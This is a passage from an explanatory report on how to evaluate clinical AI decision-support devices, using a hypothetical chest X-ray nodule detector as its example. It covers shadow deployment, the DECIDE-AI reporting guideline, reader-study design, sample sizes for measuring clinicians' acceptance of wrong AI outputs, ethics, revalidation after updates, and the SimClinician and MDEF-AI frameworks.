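In shadow deployment, the device runs on live data but clinicians do not see its output. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists faults that this can reveal but testing on stored cases cannot, such as inputs that fail to arrive, slow results and an unmanageable number of alerts. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS service that ran chest X-ray software this way and used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

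The NHS researchers point out that hiding the output removed any risk of automation bias during the evaluation. Hiding it also meant the evaluation could not provide evidence about automation bias. A manufacturer should therefore not present a successful shadow deployment as evidence that clinicians use the device well.

Shadow deployment can improve a reader study, though, by supplying real errors the device makes at the hospital where it will be used. That is a good reason to start it early and run the two side by side. If the reader study comes first and the shadow data then reveal a new kind of error, the researchers should test clinicians on that error too.

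Finding errors takes more work than running the software. If the radiologist and the software both miss a nodule on an X-ray, nobody has a reason to look again. To find these misses, researchers need an independent reading, or later scans, for a random sample of the X-rays on which neither flagged a nodule.

This step has no standard method. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that researchers use different terms for silent trials, report them differently, and have no formal guidance to follow.

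### The small live study and DECIDE-AI

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the first small studies in which an AI system's output affects real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022). The checklist has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI.

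It is most useful here because it counts clinicians as study participants alongside patients. Researchers report how they recruited the clinicians, how many they planned to include and why, and what training they gave them. They also report how often clinicians agreed with the AI, why they departed from its recommendations, when they changed their minds because of it, and how their performance changed with practice. Other items cover errors, harm, and any changes to the software during the study.

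Researchers often don't report how clinicians respond to AI advice. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review of 11 studies, found none that reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. Only two had planned in advance how they would monitor harm to patients.

Vasey and colleagues describe the DECIDE-AI checklist as a set of minimum reporting standards, not a guide to conducting research. A badly designed study could therefore satisfy every item. The checklist omits trust and the interpretability of output because researchers had no generally accepted way to measure either. It makes a comparison group optional because the small studies it covers can seldom show whether a device improves care.

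*First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery*, a recent study, tested software that outlines anatomy on live video during surgery on the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain. The researchers followed DECIDE-AI and reported the system's failures and the improvements they made. They studied one surgical team at one hospital and at first used the software for training, not to guide the operation. This is a sensible way to begin when a mistake could injure the patient's brain, but results from one team are limited evidence of how other surgeons would respond.

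For the chest X-ray device, a live study might include 500 patients, with a second radiologist reading every X-ray without the software before the patient leaves the hospital. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, the study will contain about 25 wrong outputs. If clinicians accept six of them (24%), the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 45%. The study could therefore detect an acceptance rate far above the one measured in the reader study, but it could not confirm the reader study's figure. If none of the 500 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 170.

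Only a larger trial can show whether patients live longer or avoid complications, and even the Kenyan trial described earlier was too small to settle this for the software it tested. Other questions can only be answered by monitoring the device after release, such as whether clinicians check its output less after a year, whether they lose skill, and whether a rare error appears once it has read a million X-rays. A manufacturer can't have those answers before release, but it can state which ones are missing and how it will look for them.

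### A reader study for an imagined chest X-ray device

The hypothetical device marks suspected lung nodules on chest X-rays or displays "no findings". It is wrong in 5% of cases. Its manufacturer wants to sell it to radiology and emergency departments, and has developed a safeguard, an amber label on outputs that the software rates as uncertain.

| Feature | Choice |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the patient needs a CT scan |
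| Clinicians | 96, with 24 each of junior radiologists, senior radiologists, junior emergency doctors and senior emergency doctors |
| Safeguard | Half of each group, chosen at random, sees the amber labels |
| X-rays per clinician | 200: 155 correct all-clears, 35 correct marks, 5 false alarms and 5 misses |
| Reading time | 100 X-rays with no limit and 100 with a limit of 20 seconds |
| Comparison without AI | 24 more clinicians, six from each group, read X-rays from the same collection unaided |
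| Primary outcome | Share of wrong outputs that clinicians accept |
| Harm outcome | Share of correct outputs that clinicians reject |
| Interactions tested | Safeguard with experience, with reading time, and with type of error |

A clinician who accepts the AI's false alarm orders an unnecessary scan, while one who accepts its miss sends home a patient with a nodule. The researchers report the two errors separately as well as together because the second is usually worse.

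The wrong outputs should be mistakes the device itself made on stored X-rays, with later scans used to establish the right answer. Raees and Papangelis warn that people may not respond to an unrealistic AI as they would to a real one, and that volunteers recruited online are a poor substitute for the people who will use a system. The study's researchers collect 80 wrong outputs and give each clinician a different set of ten. If everyone saw the same ten, the result might depend on one or two unusually convincing mistakes.

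The amber labels also come from the real software, so some wrong outputs will have no label. Clinicians may take the absence of a label as reassurance, so the researchers should check whether clinicians who see the labels accept more of the unlabelled errors than clinicians who don't. Each clinician works either with the labels throughout or without them throughout, because clinicians who had used the labels might still be reassured by their absence after they were removed.

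Clinicians see the X-ray and the output together, as they would in the product, and do not record a first judgement. The unaided group provides the baseline instead. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how to estimate acceptance from such a comparison. Suppose 20% of unaided clinicians miss a nodule, and 52% miss it when the software does too. Of every 100 clinicians, 80 would have been right unaided, and the software has changed the answers of 32 of them, or 40%. The paper counts acceptance as zero in cases where clinicians seem to move away from the AI. With only a few readers per X-ray, many of those movements would be due to chance, and it would be safer to keep the negative values.

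The harm outcome, how often clinicians reject correct outputs, matters because correct outputs are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so a small rise in rejections can cancel the labels' benefit. At the device's real error rate of 5%, 50 of every 1,000 X-rays get a wrong output. If the labels cut acceptance of those wrong outputs from 40% to 25%, they prevent 7.5 errors. But if they also make clinicians reject an extra 0.8% of the 950 correct outputs, they cause 7.6 new errors.

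This study could not reliably measure such a small increase in rejections of correct outputs. If clinicians normally reject 5% of correct outputs, and responses from the same clinician are only slightly correlated (0.02), the confidence interval would extend about 1.4 percentage points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 0.8 points would take about three times as many clinicians. The study can rule out a very large increase, but it might miss a smaller one. Before the study starts, the researchers should state this limit and decide how many unnecessary scans they would accept to find one more nodule.

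Researchers should register all these choices publicly before collecting data. Jabbour and colleagues registered diagnostic accuracy as their primary outcome but gave most space in the paper to treatment decisions. They explained why and reported both outcomes, but readers can check for this kind of change only if the study was registered.

### How many clinicians the study needs

The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong output from 40% to 25%, using the usual 5% two-sided significance level. If every response were independent, the number of wrong outputs needed in each arm (with and without the safeguard) would be

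(1.96 × √(2 × 0.325 × 0.675) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75))² ÷ (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 152.

Here 0.325 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance level and that chance of detection.

But responses from the same clinician are not independent. With a within-clinician correlation of 0.2, a clinician who has accepted one wrong output has a 52% chance of accepting the next, compared with 40% for clinicians in general. Ten responses from one person therefore contain less information than one response from each of ten people. The correction is

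1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8.

Each arm needs about 426 wrong outputs (152 × 2.8), which takes 43 clinicians seeing ten each. The design includes 48 clinicians per arm so that the study can lose a tenth of them. At a 5% error rate, each clinician has to read 200 X-rays to see ten wrong outputs.

The correlation is a guess until someone measures it. The study would need 29 clinicians per arm if the correlation were 0.1, and 57 if it were 0.3. A small pilot would help but would give only a rough estimate.

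Clustering also severely limits what some published experiments can establish. In the 2023 lung cancer pilot, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, six radiologists each saw 12 wrong outputs in a session. If responses from the same radiologist had a correlation of 0.2, those 72 responses would be worth about 22 independent ones.

Researchers can trade clinicians against reading time:

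| Wrong outputs per clinician | Clinicians per arm | X-rays each, at a 5% error rate | Total readings in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 20 | 6,080 |
| 2 | 92 | 40 | 7,360 |
| 5 | 55 | 100 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 43 | 200 | 17,200 |
| 20 | 37 | 400 | 29,600 |

Clinicians are hard to recruit and each one needs training on the device, so it is better to recruit fewer of them for longer sessions, even though recruiting more for shorter sessions would take far fewer readings in total. Showing each clinician more than ten wrong outputs is not worthwhile, because doubling everyone's work reduces the number of clinicians needed by only six per arm.

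Some trials need fewer people because they use a score as the outcome. *Trust or Verify?*, a trial of doctors using a language model, was registered with a plan to enroll 25 doctors per arm and detect a difference of eight percentage points in average diagnostic reasoning scores. A score for a whole set of cases can be more precise than a handful of yes-or-no answers, but it cannot separate over-reliance from under-reliance.

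### Why interactions need more clinicians

An interaction here means that the safeguard works better under some conditions than others. Suppose the labels reduce acceptance of wrong output by 22.5 points among juniors and 7.5 among seniors. The average effect and the difference between the groups are then both 15 points, but detecting the difference takes about four times as many clinicians. Each group contains only half the sample, which doubles the variance of its estimated effect, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again.

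The effect of reading time is much easier to test because every clinician works both with and without the time limit. Someone who tends to trust software will do so in both conditions, so the tendency cancels out when the researchers compare them.

| What the study tries to detect | Clinicians per arm |
|---|---|
| A 15-point effect of the safeguard | 43 |
| A 15-point difference in that effect between normal and short reading time | 49 |
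| A 15-point difference in that effect between juniors and seniors | 171 |
| A 7.5-point difference between normal and short reading time | 195 |
| A 7.5-point difference between juniors and seniors | 681 |

These figures are approximate. They assume ten wrong outputs per clinician and a correlation of 0.2, and the figures for reading time also assume that hurry affects clinicians similarly. With 48 per arm, the study has a reasonable chance of detecting a large effect of reading time. It would detect a difference between juniors and seniors only if it were nearly 30 points, for instance if the labels did nothing for one group and helped the other a great deal.

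It is still worth testing whether a safeguard's effect depends on experience, because the manufacturer would want to know if it helped only senior clinicians. But a result that is not statistically significant would not show that the labels work equally well for everyone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment on advice about vehicle listings, handles this well by treating differences too small for it to detect as unresolved. With 60 people in each of four groups, it could detect an average effect of 3.7 percentage points or more, but an effect within one condition had to be at least 5.9 points.

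When a study has several groups and conditions, simple sample-size formulas become unreliable and simulation is a better way to choose the number of participants. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a statistical model to a pilot with 57 people, used it to simulate studies with 100 to 500 participants, and chose 300 because simulated studies of that size usually detected the effects. Small pilots can exaggerate effects, so planners should also simulate weaker effects than the pilot found.

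### The problem of added errors

Researchers can shorten a study by adding AI errors. If the software is normally wrong on 5% of X-rays, a clinician would have to read about 200 to see ten errors, but only about 20 if half of the outputs were wrong. But a clinician who notices that the software is wrong half the time will stop trusting it. The study would then underestimate how often clinicians accept errors from a device that is nearly always right, and the manufacturer might conclude that its device is safer than it is.

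The problem is worst when errors are obvious or when participants learn the correct answers as they go. A radiologist who gets no feedback may not notice that the software has missed five faint nodules. This is a good reason to withhold feedback during the study, although the study then cannot show what clinicians would learn from their patients' outcomes.

In studies of chest X-ray software, it is harder to include enough misses than enough false alarms. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* tested three products and found between 0.065 and 0.147 false alarms per examination. At those rates, 200 X-rays would contain 13 to 29 false alarms without anyone adding them. But if one person in 100 has a nodule and the software misses a fifth of nodules, a clinician would have to read 2,500 X-rays to encounter five misses. The imagined study avoids this by including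 40 abnormal X-rays in every 200, which keeps the software's error rate realistic but makes nodules unrealistically common. Clinicians may search harder as a result, so the study may underestimate omission errors.

The simplest remedy is to keep the real error rate and spread the errors over longer sessions. This works for X-rays because they are quick to read. If a clinician reads 100 X-rays at a minute each without the time limit and 100 at 20 seconds each with it, the reading takes about two and a quarter hours, which the researchers can divide into four sessions. But 200 written cases at ten minutes each would take each clinician 33 hours, and few doctors would agree to that.

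Another way to maintain some trust in the AI during a study is to begin with correct outputs. Festor and colleagues made every doctor's first case a safe one and used more safe cases than unsafe ones. Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment also began with correct suggestions. This is easy to do, but participants may lose that trust after the first obvious mistake.

Researchers can also measure how the error rate itself affects clinicians' behaviour. They might randomly assign clinicians to software that is wrong 5%, 10% or 20% of the time, which would require 200, 100 or 50 X-rays to include ten errors. If clinicians accept about the same share of the errors in all three groups, later studies of similar devices can use the 50-X-ray version. If they accept 40% at the lowest error rate and 25% at the highest, the added errors have reduced acceptance as much as the safeguard is supposed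 to. Detecting that difference would take another 43 clinicians per group, so this approach suits a research programme better than a single product.

Longer sessions are the best choice for the imagined device. For slow tasks, such as diagnosing a written case, researchers will have to add errors. They should then report how often clinicians accepted the first error they saw, as well as the average across all errors. The first-error rate is less precise because it uses only one response per clinician, but no earlier error can have affected it.

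### Modelling clinicians and cases

Some clinicians accept more errors than others, and some errors fool more people than others. The usual way to allow for both is a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the odds that a clinician accepts a particular wrong output:

log(odds of acceptance) = baseline + safeguard + reading time + error type + experience + specialty + interactions + clinician + X-ray.

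The last two terms are random effects, which treat the clinicians and X-rays in the study as samples from all those the device might be used with, so that the result applies beyond these 96 people and 80 mistakes. Statisticians call these effects crossed because each clinician reads many X-rays and several clinicians read each X-ray. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that used this kind of model, with random effects for patients and clinicians.

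A statistical model that ignores differences between X-rays could make the findings look more certain than they are. The safeguard might work very well on 20 blurred images and not at all on the rest. The researchers should let the safeguard's effect vary from one X-ray to another if they have enough data to estimate that variation.

Researchers also need to choose in advance the scale on which they will compare the safeguard's effect between groups. Suppose the labels reduce acceptance from 60% to 45% among juniors and from 20% to 10% among seniors. Juniors benefit more in percentage points (15 against 10), but seniors benefit more in odds (a 56% reduction against 45%). The statistical model measures effects in odds, but patients are affected by the number of errors, so the researchers should convert the results to percentage points before saying who benefits more. They should also adjust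 for testing three interactions. Without an adjustment, the chance of at least one false finding is about 14% even if the safeguard works equally well for everyone.

### Observation, ethics and debriefing

Clinicians in a study may check the software more carefully than usual because they know someone is watching, or less carefully because they know no patient will suffer. Nobody can say in general which effect is larger. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between clinicians with and without the labels, because both groups know they are in a study. But manufacturers should not assume that a 25% acceptance rate in a reader study will be the same on a ward.

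Researchers can reduce the effect of being observed by describing the study as one about reading X-rays with AI and not mentioning over-reliance. In the sepsis experiment, participants did not know that others were receiving different kinds of AI advice. In one condition of the lung cancer pilot, the researchers told radiologists that the AI's results would not be saved for the evaluation, but the radiologists still made more errors when the AI was wrong. In the live study, researchers can use automatic logs to check whether behaviour changes after the first few weeks, when participants may have stopped thinking about being observed.

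Researchers should justify this concealment and limit it. Before clinicians agree to take part, they should know that the software can be wrong and that they will not learn the study's full purpose until the end. Afterwards, the researchers should show them which outputs were wrong and explain why. Festor and colleagues told all their participants that the researchers had invented the AI's recommendations, so that the experiment would not affect how doctors viewed real systems later. When a study uses a real device, debriefing is also needed so that a doctor who accepted a false "no findings" does not leave believing that the X-ray was normal.

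Individual results should stay confidential, because a hospital might otherwise discipline a doctor who accepted eight of ten errors. Ten responses are too few to judge anyone, and doctors who feared discipline would not volunteer.

Ethics review is usually lighter for studies without patients. For example, a review board exempted the written-case study by Jabbour and colleagues. In the United States, shadow deployment typically qualifies for a faster form of review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, though the board must still decide whether the software is a medical device.

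Shadow deployment raises an ethical problem because the hidden software may correctly mark a cancer that the radiologist missed, and researchers who open the results six months later will find a patient who could have been treated. One solution is to have a separate radiologist review serious disagreements within a few days and alert the patient's doctor if necessary. The deployment would then affect some patients' care, but it would be indefensible to leave a known cancer untreated to avoid affecting the study's data.

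### When an update requires a repeat

*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering revalidation after changes to a system's model, instructions, knowledge sources, interface or permissions. That covers nearly every update, so manufacturers need a way to decide which updates require new studies with clinicians.

They can start by running the old and new versions on the same stored X-rays and comparing individual errors, not just overall error rates. If both versions are wrong on 5% of X-rays, but the old one mostly raised false alarms and the new one mostly misses nodules, clinicians face a different task. A new reader study is also necessary if the update changes what clinicians see, when they see it, or who is meant to use the device. If the outputs and display are identical, as after a security fix, clinicians have nothing new to respond to.

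Between these extremes, a smaller study may be enough. Suppose the new version gives a different output on 2% of X-rays. Researchers could test clinicians on a set that includes many of those cases and compare the results with the original study. They should repeat the full study if clinicians accept a clearly larger share of the new errors than they did of the old ones.

Vasey and colleagues accept that developers may improve a system during the live study, provided they do so safely and report what they changed, when and why. The results then cover several versions, so a larger trial should wait until the design is settled.

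### What SimClinician and MDEF-AI can contribute

SimClinician, the simulation with rule-based psychologists described earlier, is meant to test the interface of a mental health AI. Cenacchi and colleagues ran 10,000 cases under each of 48 combinations of display, explanations, time, decision style and an extra confirmation step.

The 22.9-percentage-point rise in acceptance with the extra step follows from the program's rules. Agreeing with the AI takes one click, while overriding it requires the extra step. When an override is unlikely enough under the rules, the program changes it to an acceptance, so making overrides harder can only raise acceptance. The figure also combines acceptances of correct and wrong suggestions. Cenacchi and colleagues call the extra step a guardrail, but in a real clinic it might increase over-reliance by making the AI's mistakes harder to reject.

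The researchers checked one part of the system, the prediction model's probabilities, against data from real people. For depression, an adjustment reduced the average gap between predicted and observed rates from 0.128 to 0.028. For post-traumatic stress disorder, the gap was still 0.171. They have not compared the simulated psychologists with real ones, and they recommend small pilots with clinicians to correct the rules.

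SimClinician could still save time before a reader study. It operates the real buttons and records every choice, so it can reveal a broken screen or a missing log entry before 96 doctors spend an afternoon on the study.

*MDEF-AI* is a framework for planning evaluations, based on a review of 52 publications. It links a system's design to how clinicians respond, the quality of their decisions and patient safety, and accounts for the effects of working conditions and changes over time. Its six steps cover the setting, the system, the interaction, the clinician's response, the outcomes, and what to track over the following months. The framework is meant for devices already in use, but the same steps can help a manufacturer find gaps in its studies before deployment.

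The framework's most useful idea is "AI omission trust", the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. This overlaps a good deal with the older idea of omission errors, but it leads to a practical measurement. Researchers can compare how often clinicians do their own checks when the AI gives no alert and when there is no AI. For a sepsis alert, they might count how often staff recheck a patient's vital signs. The framework also recommends simulations with planted misses, like those in the chest X-ray study.

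Some of the framework's claims go too far. It says that asking clinicians to decide before seeing the output cannot protect them when the AI flags nothing, because no recommendation prompts the decision. That may be true of a sepsis alert that never fires, but a radiologist can record a judgement on every X-ray before seeing whether the software has marked it. The framework also says that records show no trace of the AI flagging nothing, but chest X-ray software can log each "no findings" result with the time and software version.

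The paper describes MDEF-AI as an untested conceptual framework. Nobody has shown that evaluations based on it find more problems than evaluations without it, and the framework does not include validated measures of its main concepts. A manufacturer can use it as a checklist, but completing it would not be evidence that a device is safe.
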